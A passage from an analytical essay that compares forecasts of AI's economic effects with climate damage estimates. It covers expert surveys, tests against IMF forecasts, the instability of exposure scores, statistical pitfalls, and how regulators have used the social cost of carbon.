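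These tests also need a deadline. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) predicts that AI will take five to eight years to appear in the productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. He runs an AI company and has an interest in predicting a short delay, but his forecast can at least be proved wrong. If the count starts at ChatGPT's launch, the eight years end in late 2030. Supporters of the J-curve could move the starting date with each new generation of models, so a lack of gains by late 2030 would count against them only if they fixed that date now.

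## Can expert surveys or past outcomes tell us which estimates to trust?

National statistics can't yet show which AI forecast is right, and nobody can yet check a climate damage estimate for 2100. People who need a number now can ask experts or test which models would have improved past forecasts. Economists have tried both for climate damage but have mostly run surveys for AI.

### Nineteen experts on climate damage

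In the early 1990s William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts about the economic harm warming might do. In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he reported an enormous range of answers and a wide gap between mainstream economists and natural scientists. By Condon's count, the experts were ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists and engineers, and all 19 were men.

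He gave them three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave low, middle and high estimates of the loss of world output. *Climate Change Policy: Quantifying Uncertainties for Damages and Optimal Carbon Taxes* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) published 18 respondents' answers for the two scenarios that end in 2090.

| Average of the middle estimates | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
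|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists' average estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming is nearly nine times the mainstream group's, but it seems to come from only two people. All six of their published averages (low, middle and high for each scenario) equal the averages of the same two respondents, who put the loss at 21% and 5%. Of the 18 respondents, 15 gave a middle estimate of 3% or less.

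With so few respondents, the result depends heavily on how a researcher combines their answers. When Nordhaus used the survey to study uncertainty in DICE, he left out the three highest and three lowest estimates. Trimming the middle estimates for 3°C of warming in this way halves their average, from 3.6% to 1.8%, and removes every natural scientist's answer. Roughgarden and Schneider kept everyone and ran DICE a thousand times with damage curves drawn from the full range of answers. The average optimal carbon tax for 1995 was $40 per ton of carbon, compared with $5 in the original model. About a third of the increase came from the higher average damage, and the rest from how DICE responds to occasional catastrophic outcomes.

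Nordhaus's scenarios fixed the amount of warming, but his experts may have pictured different physical effects from it. They also differed about what to count, since those who expected large losses tended to put more of them outside the national accounts. Two experts could therefore have agreed about GDP and given very different estimates of total damage. One climate scientist told Nordhaus that he marvelled at economists' willingness to estimate damage from a single global temperature.

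The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University later surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. The 365 who replied estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce GDP by about 10%, which is much closer to the natural scientists' answer in 1994. This shows that opinion among specialists has changed, but it is weak evidence that 10% is right. Climate economists read the same damage studies that modellers use, so their answers partly summarise those studies.

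### What economists expect from AI

The largest comparable survey on AI is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about world politics) and 401 members of the public.

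They described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days.

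An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person at it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI agents already finish many programming jobs that take a person a day or more, so the slow scenario now looks too cautious for software, although it also covers other work.

| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid |
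|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5% is slightly above recent growth of 2.4%, and above most official and private forecasts, which are near 2%. Even if AI could outperform people at most work by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.3 to 3.5%. Many expected firms to take decades to adopt AI fully, as they did with electricity and computers. Others pointed to an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. The economists were much less sure about this rapid case, and their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7%.

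These medians may not reflect the settled view of the profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, called the 69 "leading economists" in its summary, but only two came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and continent, which made little difference to the main results.

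The agreement between groups is also a weaker reason to trust their forecasts than it seems. The survey website prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suspect that people may have stayed too close to them. That would help explain why the public's growth forecast was almost the same as that of economists who study technology. The two groups agreed much less about policy, with 57% of the public but only 14% of the economists supporting a government job guarantee.

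### Is the disagreement about AI or the economy?

Two people can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how that progress will affect the economy. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect growth of 2% if AI progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid, but Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and the difference comes entirely from their disagreement about AI progress. If instead both gave rapid progress a 20% chance, but Ana expected it to bring 3% growth and Ben 5%, their forecasts would again be 2.2% and 2.6%, this time entirely because they disagree about its effect on the economy.

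Karger and colleagues used people's answers for each scenario to separate disagreement about AI's economic effects from disagreement about AI progress. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement between economists about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, while disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for 0.3%. Almost all of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The first kind of disagreement spread the forecasts by about 0.6 percentage points, and the second by less than 0.1.

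The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average odds of each scenario gives 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast. An economist with these expectations who became certain of rapid progress would raise the overall forecast by only 0.8 percentage points.

The method somewhat understates disagreement about AI, because it combined the slow and moderate scenarios and so counted disagreement over which was likelier as disagreement about the economy. This probably doesn't overturn the result. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, and moving 43 percentage points of probability from moderate to slow lowers expected growth by only about 0.26 points. Respondents may also have imagined different AI abilities under the same label, although their written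 explanations suggest that most pictured something similar.

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. He compared published forecasts, some of which assume that machines will soon do all work, while the survey asked mostly economists who did not expect anything so extreme. Both conclusions can be right, because Acemoglu and Epoch AI may disagree largely about what AI will be able to do, while typical economists disagree mostly about what firms and workers will do with it.

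A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were little different. So news of better AI models is unlikely to make economists agree more about growth. Evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI, and what they gain from it, would probably help more.

### Testing damage functions against IMF forecasts

Surveys record beliefs, which may all be wrong in the same direction. Emmerling and colleagues instead asked whether climate damage functions could explain errors in the IMF's growth forecasts, which cover more than 180 countries and extend up to five years ahead.

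They found no evidence that IMF economists systematically used climate projections, especially before 2016. They therefore treated the IMF's forecasts as estimates of what would have happened without unusual weather or further warming.

They checked this choice with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They ran Burke and colleagues' regression on actual growth, then on the growth the IMF had forecast. Actual growth varied with temperature, much as Burke and colleagues had found, but forecasts made one to five years ahead mostly did not. They did the same with a regression from Kahn and colleagues. Across both regressions, 2 of the 20 temperature coefficients for these forecasts were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

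Emmerling and colleagues argue that this also supports the regressions. If the link between heat and growth came from slow national trends, IMF economists should have foreseen those trends, and the link would have appeared in their forecasts. The argument is fair, but it doesn't rule out trends the forecasters missed.

Next, they took the forecasts made each autumn from 2010 to 2014 and adjusted them using nine damage functions:

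adjusted forecast = IMF forecast × (1 + predicted effect of the weather since the forecast)

Suppose a country's GDP per person starts at 100, the IMF forecasts 110 and the actual figure is 107. A damage function that predicts a 1% loss lowers the forecast to 108.9, and the error falls from 3 to 1.9.

Finally, they averaged the errors across countries and years. Without any adjustment, the average error was 6.25% of a country's starting GDP per person.

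| Adjustment to the IMF's forecasts | Change in average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Howard and Sterner's damage function, 2025 version | −0.36 |
| An earlier function (2022) by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz | −0.17 |
| DICE-2023 | −0.06 |
| Burke and colleagues | −0.04 |
| Bilal and Känzig | +0.25 |
| Random yearly shocks of plus or minus 1% | +0.10 |
| Removing the IMF's average optimism | −0.56 |

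The best damage functions cut the error in IMF forecasts by 0.1 to 0.4 points, or at most about 6%. Lowering every forecast by the IMF's average error worked better than any of them. IMF forecasts have tended to be too optimistic since the 1970s, before the world had warmed much, so any function that predicts losses almost everywhere will appear to improve them, whether or not warming caused the shortfalls.

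The damage functions did much worse on a harder test, predicting which countries would fall furthest short of their forecasts. Most of the improvement came from lowering the world average, and several functions made the differences between countries less accurate. These results therefore give only weak support to the functions that scored best. The same problem affects Emmerling and colleagues' estimate that warming since 2010 had left Europe's GDP 1.0% lower by 2023, because they gave the most weight to the functions that had reduced the error most.

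The evidence against the most severe function is stronger. Bilal and Känzig's estimates implied that GDP per person would shrink or stagnate from 2014 to 2019 in several countries, including Canada, Japan, Egypt and Madagascar, but these countries' economies grew. Anyone defending the estimates would have to believe that these countries would otherwise have grown much faster than the IMF expected, even though its forecasts are usually too high. However, the same function did reduce the error when Emmerling and colleagues looked only at the fifth year of each forecast.

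None of this shows which function is right about 2100. The world warmed by only about 0.2°C during the test, and five years is too short to show whether losses fade or build up. Burke and colleagues' projection implies annual growth 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. Even if that slowdown had already begun, it would have lowered GDP by only about 1.5% after five years, far less than the IMF's average forecast error of about 10.5% by then.

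### Could the same test work for AI?

In principle, economists could test estimates of AI's economic effect in the same way. The IMF published its autumn 2022 growth forecasts, which run to 2027, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. A researcher could add the AI gains predicted by each economic model to those forecasts and see which model brings them closest to actual growth.

The gains so far are probably too small for past outcomes to show reliably which estimates to trust. Over the three and a half years to mid-2026, AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.25% at Acemoglu's rate and about 2.4% at Aghion and Bunel's. By comparison, the IMF's growth forecasts were off by about 2.5 percentage points in a typical year of the 2010s, although its errors are smaller for rich countries.

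The IMF's optimism would also distort the test, this time by making correct models look wrong. Suppose the IMF forecasts that GDP will reach 110, and it reaches 109, including one point that AI added. Adding that point to the forecast gives 111, which doubles the error. A researcher would have to remove the average bias first, then check whether countries that use more AI did better against their forecasts than countries that use less.

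The pandemic causes a different problem, because forecasts from 2019 missed it and those from 2022 were made while economies were still recovering and central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation. Emmerling and colleagues left out 2020 to 2023 because of such shocks, but a test of AI can't skip the years when people began to use it.

The data-centre boom might be the hardest distortion to remove. Its contribution to US GDP could easily exceed the gain from using AI so far. In a test based on GDP, that construction would look like evidence for whichever model predicted large productivity gains. Testing against total factor productivity instead would help, though economists measure it less reliably than GDP.

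A placebo test would be useful here too. If the countries or industries that now use the most AI were already beating their forecasts in the 2010s, AI can't fully explain why they beat them later. Newer forecasts will also be less useful as a baseline because forecasters increasingly allow for AI in their numbers, so a forecast made in 2026 can't be used to estimate what growth would have been without it.

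### Checking forecasts that have dates

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is simpler, but few of the early AI forecasts can be tested this way. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, but only after wide adoption. If that means adoption by half of businesses, the starting date depends on which survey of AI use one believes. The recent pickup in productivity growth, at 1.1 points, is close to the forecast, but most of it probably has older causes.

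Other early forecasts are even harder to check. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth a roughly 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, a forecast that can't be proved wrong this century.

More recent forecasts are easier to score. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects US growth of 3 to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

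| Forecast | What it predicts | When we will know |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's GATE, default settings | 23% growth in 2027 | 2028 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | US growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–29 | 2030 |
| Levanon | US growth of 3–4% a year through 2031, without a recession | 2032 |
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | About 2034 |

GATE's own developers doubt its figure, but it will be easy to check against actual outcomes. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity may never be easy to check, because productivity can change by more than that in a single year for reasons unrelated to AI.

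Moll's bet against a year of 15% growth by the end of 2033 is clearer than most forecasts because both sides agreed in advance what would count. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Andrew Ho put up $200,000 of the $240,000 staked against MacAskill and two partners. In November, EconoTimes reported different stakes and more participants, including podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and economist Robin Hanson, but the same four-to-one odds.

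We can't tell from the odds exactly how likely either side thinks such a year is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 19% should both be willing to bet alongside Moll. MacAskill's side may also need to think the chance is well above 20%, because winning money is worth less if everyone has suddenly become richer.

We will probably learn much less if Moll wins. A sceptic might give explosive growth a 1% chance and an optimist 20%. If it happens, the optimist will have rated the outcome 20 times as likely as the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have rated the outcome only about 1.2 times as likely as the optimist did (99% against 80%). A decade of ordinary growth would therefore be only slight evidence against someone who had thought explosive growth possible but unlikely.

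## Which of the climate failures are likely to recur in AI estimates?

Climate economists made seven kinds of mistake that could recur in estimates of AI's effect on the economy. Five already appear in those estimates, and the other two are likely to.

| What went wrong in climate economics | In AI estimates | A test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| One specification or input decides the result | Already visible | Rerun with every reasonable alternative and report the range |
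| Readers take a one-time gain for lasting growth | Likely | Ask how much the forecast adds to growth in year 11 |
| Curves agree on small changes and split on large ones | Already visible | Run each model with 5%, 50% and 90% of tasks automated |
| One bad source or unusual unit drives the result | Already visible in regressions, unlikely in simple forecasts | Leave out each source, country or occupation in turn |
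| Related observations count as independent | Likely | Replace the real AI scores with random ones |
| Effects that are hard to price drop out | Already visible | List each omission with its likely direction and size |
| Institutions adopt a number before anyone replicates it | Already visible, on a smaller scale | Ask who outside the team has reproduced it |

### Rival scores for the same jobs

Many studies of AI and jobs depend on an exposure score, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. The most widely used scores are the GPT-4 ratings from 2023, which Acemoglu used. A task scores 1 if AI alone could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, ½ if that would need extra software or the ability to read images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

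*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out that the ½ is a choice rather than a measurement. Suppose an occupation has ten equal tasks: two that AI alone can speed up, six that need extra software and two that AI can't help with. Its score is 0.5, but it would be 0.2 if the weight were 0 instead of ½, and 0.8 if the weight were 1. Mouchel and colleagues also built their own index from the ratings of seven AI models. It counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when the weight was ½, and more when the weight was 0.

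Exposure scores also depend on which AI model produces them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions, and the average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. In a regression on county employment, the choice of model could turn a significant loss from AI into an insignificant gain. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, written by one of the team for IZA World of Labor, reports that the share of occupations with high exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across four models. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the team calls the method circular because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach.

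Other researchers build scores from records of what people ask AI systems to do, which avoids asking a model to judge itself. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same regression with each of ten such scores on 13.1 million yearly records of Americans. Changing only the score changed the estimated effect on employment by up to a factor of 1.9. The estimate even changed sign when the score was built from consumers' conversations with Claude instead of business customers' conversations.

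The cause is that a platform's users don't resemble the workforce. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the workforce, the estimated effects shrank by 42% to 93%.

Some comparisons are more reassuring. EIG (2025) got similar results about AI and jobs from five exposure measures. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.95 between countries' average exposure under two rival scores. But two scores can be highly correlated and still show very different levels of exposure. If one score is always three times the other, their correlation is 1, yet Acemoglu's formula gives gains three times as large with the higher score.

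Rival scores are also less independent than they look. Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude counts a task only if the 2023 scores rate it as exposed, so a task that GPT-4 rated 0 can't count, however much people use Claude for it. Similarly, the IPCC range that DICE once seemed to match was less independent than it appeared. Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that two of the most-cited scores largely measure how much thinking a job involves. If that's right, a regression that uses them could attribute to AI the effects of anything that hurt office work after 2022.

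Higher interest rates may be one such cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used US unemployment insurance records and found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. Exposure has a large and highly significant effect after the launch in a regression that ignores interest rates, but the effect is no longer significant once the regression lets exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates.

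*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records, has a different weakness, which is that its estimate depends on which variables are controlled for. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for interest rates hardly changed this estimate, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9 points, which is not significant at the 5% level.

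The two studies don't directly conflict, because unemployment claims miss young people who never found a first job. The education result also doesn't show that AI is harmless. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education could be a rival explanation or the route by which AI has its effect, since AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. More regressions of the same kind can't distinguish between these possibilities, but publishing all the results, as Newell and colleagues did with their 800 regressions, would at least show readers how much the findings depend on the choice of regression.

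### A ten-year gain continued for fifty years

Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is a total for ten years. Someone who needs a figure for fifty years might continue at the same rate:

1.068⁵ ≈ 1.39

Productivity would then end up 39% higher instead of 6.8% higher. An economy that would grow 2% a year without AI would be 2.7 times its present size after fifty years. It would be 2.9 times its present size with the one-time 6.8% gain and 3.7 times with the mistaken 39% gain, leaving aside any extra investment.

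Aghion and Bunel's inputs don't support extending the gain from one decade to five. They assume that AI pays for itself on 30% of the economy's tasks (0.60 × 0.50) and cuts labour costs there by 40%. To repeat the gain in each of five decades, AI would have to do the same for a new 30% every time, which adds up to 150% of the economy's tasks. The gain could also continue if AI kept making the same tasks cheaper or sped up the discovery of new ideas, but either forecast would need its own evidence. The MIT Stone Center tells users of its online calculator that the yearly rate doesn't apply beyond the period they choose.

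Most forecasters are careful to distinguish a total gain in productivity from a rise in its annual growth rate, so the people who use their numbers are more likely to confuse the two. Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) reported a projection by Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), of more than 4 percentage points of productivity growth over the next decade. That seems far more likely to be a total, or about 0.4 points a year, than a 4-point rise in the annual growth rate, which would make productivity almost 50% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be.

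### Formulas that separate at large gains

The choice of formula hardly affects forecasts of small gains. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, simple multiplication gives a productivity gain of 0.72% and their full model gives 0.7%. Even in the extreme scenario, the two results differ by one percentage point.

The elasticity of substitution becomes far more important only once AI does a large share of all tasks, so checking a model against today's economy can't reveal a wrong value for it. Forecasters would have to run their models with far more automation and state where their evidence ends, as Barrage and Nordhaus did for warming above 4°C.

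### A disowned paper and a few influential countries

AI research has already had a worse data failure than the currency error in the Uzbek figures. In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student posted a paper on AI in scientific research. The paper claimed that AI had helped scientists discover 44% more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. MIT later announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor said they were making this public because the paper was influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

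Correct data can also mislead if a few countries dominate the result. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examined an index that compares growth in AI-skilled hiring with growth in all hiring. In 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024, employment grew about 0.47 percentage points more slowly when the index was one standard deviation higher.

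The sample has 144 observations, one for each country and year, but Türkiye accounts for 47% of the influence on the result by one measure and Estonia for 61% by another. The 24 countries therefore provide about as much evidence as two or three equally influential ones. The estimate is −0.35 without Türkiye and −0.73 without Estonia.

The index is also unstable. Bertamini and colleagues had two versions of it, downloaded at different times, and its sign differed between them in at least 81 of 208 cases. With the newer version, the link to employment disappeared when they left out 2021, the year Europe's labour survey changed. A break in a data series had also caused problems in the Uzbekistan case.

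Some AI researchers already run the leave-one-out test that exposed the Uzbek error, or a similar one. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) dropped up to 50 of the largest occupations in its sample of 949. Its main result became slightly stronger, while a second result moved closer to and further from statistical significance but never reached it.

A hidden error of this kind is unlikely to distort a forecast like Acemoglu's, because anyone can see its four inputs and change them. The studies that supply those inputs may still contain such an error.

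### Millions of workers, a few hundred scores

The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, but everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score. Suppose a researcher runs a regression on 4 million workers in 640 occupations, or 6,250 in each, and treats every worker as independent. A hiring freeze in call centres, say, would affect thousands of them at once. The correction is the same as for regions of one country. If ρ is now the correlation between workers in the same occupation, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

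√(1 + 6,249 × ρ)

| Correlation within an occupation | Standard error multiplied by | Independent workers the sample is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 63,000 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 13,000 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 79 | 640 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice between any two workers, yet it removes more than 98% of the apparent evidence. Adding workers doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.05, even a sample doubled to 8 million would contain only about as much information as 20 independent workers.

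Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the mistake by running their main regressions on occupations (608 for the youngest workers). They report that the results don't change much when the occupations are grouped into about 90 broader categories. Less careful researchers could easily miss the problem, as Kotz and colleagues did with regions.

Studies of local areas face a subtler version of this problem. A county's exposure is the average score of its jobs, so two distant counties with similar jobs have similar scores, and the same national events affect both. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) explains that ordinary tests find effects too often in such data, even when they allow for links between neighbouring areas. Researchers can check for this by keeping the real employment figures, replacing the exposure scores with random numbers and repeating the regression thousands of times.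 A test at the 5% level should find an "effect" in about 5% of the runs. If it finds one in 30% of them, the original standard errors were too small.

### Effects left out, and numbers adopted early

Climate economists mostly left out costs, so their estimates of damage were probably too low. AI forecasts leave out both benefits and costs. Acemoglu left out new kinds of work and faster science, and including these would raise his estimate. Neither his forecast nor Aghion and Bunel's includes the cost of AI-driven cyberattacks.

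Estimates also leave out lost training. Firms that now hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI may be short of experienced staff in ten years. Records of AI use are incomplete too, because people who lose their jobs to AI stop appearing in them. Yin and Ogut note that such data represent the workers AI replaces less well than those it helps.

Nobody can estimate every omitted effect, but a forecaster can at least say whether each omission makes the total too high or too low. If the omissions are large and their errors run in different directions, even the sign of the correction is unknown, and a token allowance like the 0.5% in DICE-2023 wouldn't help.

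Institutions have also begun using results about AI before anyone has checked them. The ECB and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the disowned MIT paper, according to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. The documents it lists date from March and April 2025, after MIT had begun its confidential inquiry but before it announced the outcome.

Exposure scores have spread much further. Mouchel and colleagues report that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum rely on such scoring methods, and that researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026. So far this reliance seems less serious than the central banks' use of the retracted climate study, because these institutions mainly use the scores to describe which workers AI might affect.

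AI estimates may be harder to replicate than climate estimates. Bearpark and colleagues were able to find the problem in the Uzbek data because Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code. Much of the evidence on AI comes from private payroll records, LinkedIn profiles and chatbot conversations, which outsiders usually can't inspect in full.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

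Weather is close to random, so regressions can estimate its effects unusually well. A hot summer hits well-run and badly run farms alike, but firms choose whether to use AI. Exposure scores avoid part of this problem because no single firm decides which tasks an occupation involves. However, exposed occupations also differ from others in education and in how they react to interest rates. AI also has no clear starting date. Frank and colleagues point out that models were improving before ChatGPT, and that employers may base hiring on what they expect AI to do later.

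Climate economists can combine data from many decades because a degree of warming was the same size in 1970 as in 2020. AI, however, changes within a single year. Frank and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024, which is about a sixteenfold increase per year.

Measures of exposure go out of date just as quickly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compared older exposure scores with a new measure of exposure to AI agents. When the regression included both, the older scores were no longer significantly linked to growth in job postings. Even a correct finding about AI from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to 2026.

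AI also has no measure equivalent to temperature. Bertamini and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Between June and August 2024, Claude's share of the comparisons fell from 34.6% to 16.4%, mainly because the site had added 14 new models. The fall could be mistaken for a collapse in Claude's standing, but its win rate against the same opponents barely changed. The AI hiring index has a similar flaw, because it can rise when other hiring shrinks, even if AI hiring doesn't grow.

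However, researchers can give a random half of a company's staff access to AI, whereas they can't randomly assign warming to counties. Experiments can also test how evidence changes employers' expectations. In one that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who were shown evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans. Trials on single tasks can't show what happens to a whole economy, though trials that randomise whole offices or firms would come closer.

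Within a few years, economists will also be able to check their forecasts of AI's effect in 2030, while climate economists must wait until 2100 to check most of theirs.

These differences probably make AI estimates better than climate estimates for the next few years and worse for later decades. Experiments can correct the assumed saving on each task, and errors in short-term forecasts will soon show. Regressions on past data are less reliable for AI at any horizon, because firms choose whether to adopt it and the technology keeps changing. Trials of today's systems help little with estimates for 2050, whereas climate economists at least have physical models of how much the planet will warm.

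### Is the parallel overdrawn?

Overlooked correlations and influential observations cause trouble throughout economics, and AI researchers arguably didn't need the climate disputes to learn about them. Many already run the right checks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, published the control that halves their result, and they describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

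The widest gaps between AI forecasts come from different assumptions about how much of the economy AI will affect. Acemoglu assumes 4.6% within ten years, while Epoch AI's model heads towards full automation, so their forecasts would differ even if neither contained a mistake of method. The climate estimates differed even for the same amount of warming. Newell and colleagues' level models gave losses of 1–3%, while the 2015 study by Burke and colleagues gave 23%.

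This is a good reason not to treat the spread of AI forecasts as proof of bad methods, but a weaker reason to dismiss the problems of large gains and long horizons, which arise whenever someone extends a formula beyond its data. A government that knew exactly which tasks AI could do in 2035 would still have to choose an elasticity of substitution. If half of all tasks were automated, that choice alone could change the forecast several hundredfold.

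## How should policymakers use such numbers?

US regulators have spent nearly two decades writing rules using a dollar value for carbon dioxide emissions that economists can't agree on. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards for light trucks because the government had put no value on the emissions they would prevent. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then picked their own values until an interagency working group set a common one in 2010.

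### The official price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

The official social cost of carbon has since changed with almost every administration. The table gives the central value for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Year set | Value | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | First common value: the average of DICE, PAGE and FUND at a 3% discount rate |
| 2013 | $43 | Newer versions of the same three models |
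| 2017 | $1–7 | Only harm inside the US, at discount rates of 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | The earlier value restored and adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | New damage estimates and a 2% discount rate |
| 2025 | None | Agencies told to stop using it |

Only the 2013 increase came purely from changes to the models. Discounting accounted for much of the changes in 2017 and 2023. $100 of harm a century from now counts as 12 cents today at a 7% discount rate, $5.20 at 3% and $13.80 at 2%. The 2022 study *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated $80 a tonne at 3% and $185 at 2%, so better evidence on damage accounts for roughly a fifth of the 2023 rise from $51, and the lower discount rate for the rest.

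*Valuing Climate Damages*, a 2017 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, advised the government to make such changes easier to follow by splitting the calculation into four modules (population and economic growth, climate, damages, and discounting), so that experts in each field could check and replace their own part. It also recommended stating the uncertainty in each module, linking the discount rate to economic growth, and updating the estimate about every five years. President Trump disbanded the working group two months later, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) largely followed the advice in its 2023 estimate. A finance ministry could similarly divide an AI forecast into capability, adoption, savings per task, and new investment.

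Leaving a harm out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as valuing it at zero. In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to leave out climate damage unless the law required them to include it (The Daily Climate, *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*). That June, the EPA proposed scrapping carbon limits for power plants, and its analysis put no money value on the extra warming (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*).

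The administration went further on 12 February 2026 and revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten human health. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) called the finding the bedrock of federal climate policy in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* and expected several legal challenges. Trump said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion, but E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* found that the costs in the EPA's own analysis exceeded the savings. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* separately estimates that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost more than $800 billion over about 25 years. The published analysis did not decide the policy, but it let outsiders see what the policy would cost.

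### Choosing when models disagree

The simplest approach is to use one central estimate. This is easy to audit, but it misleads when harm rises faster than its cause. On the DICE-2023 curve, 3°C of warming costs 3.1% of GDP. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C gives the same average warming, but the average loss is 4.5%.

A weighted average of several models uses more of the evidence, but someone has to choose the weights. The 2010 working group weighted its three models equally, mainly because it had no good basis for other weights. When AI forecasts are averaged, the highest one dominates the result. Averaging forecasts that add 0.1, 0.5 and 27 percentage points to yearly growth gives 9.2 points, which is far from all three. Even with a weight of only 1%, the highest forecast accounts for nearly half of the average.

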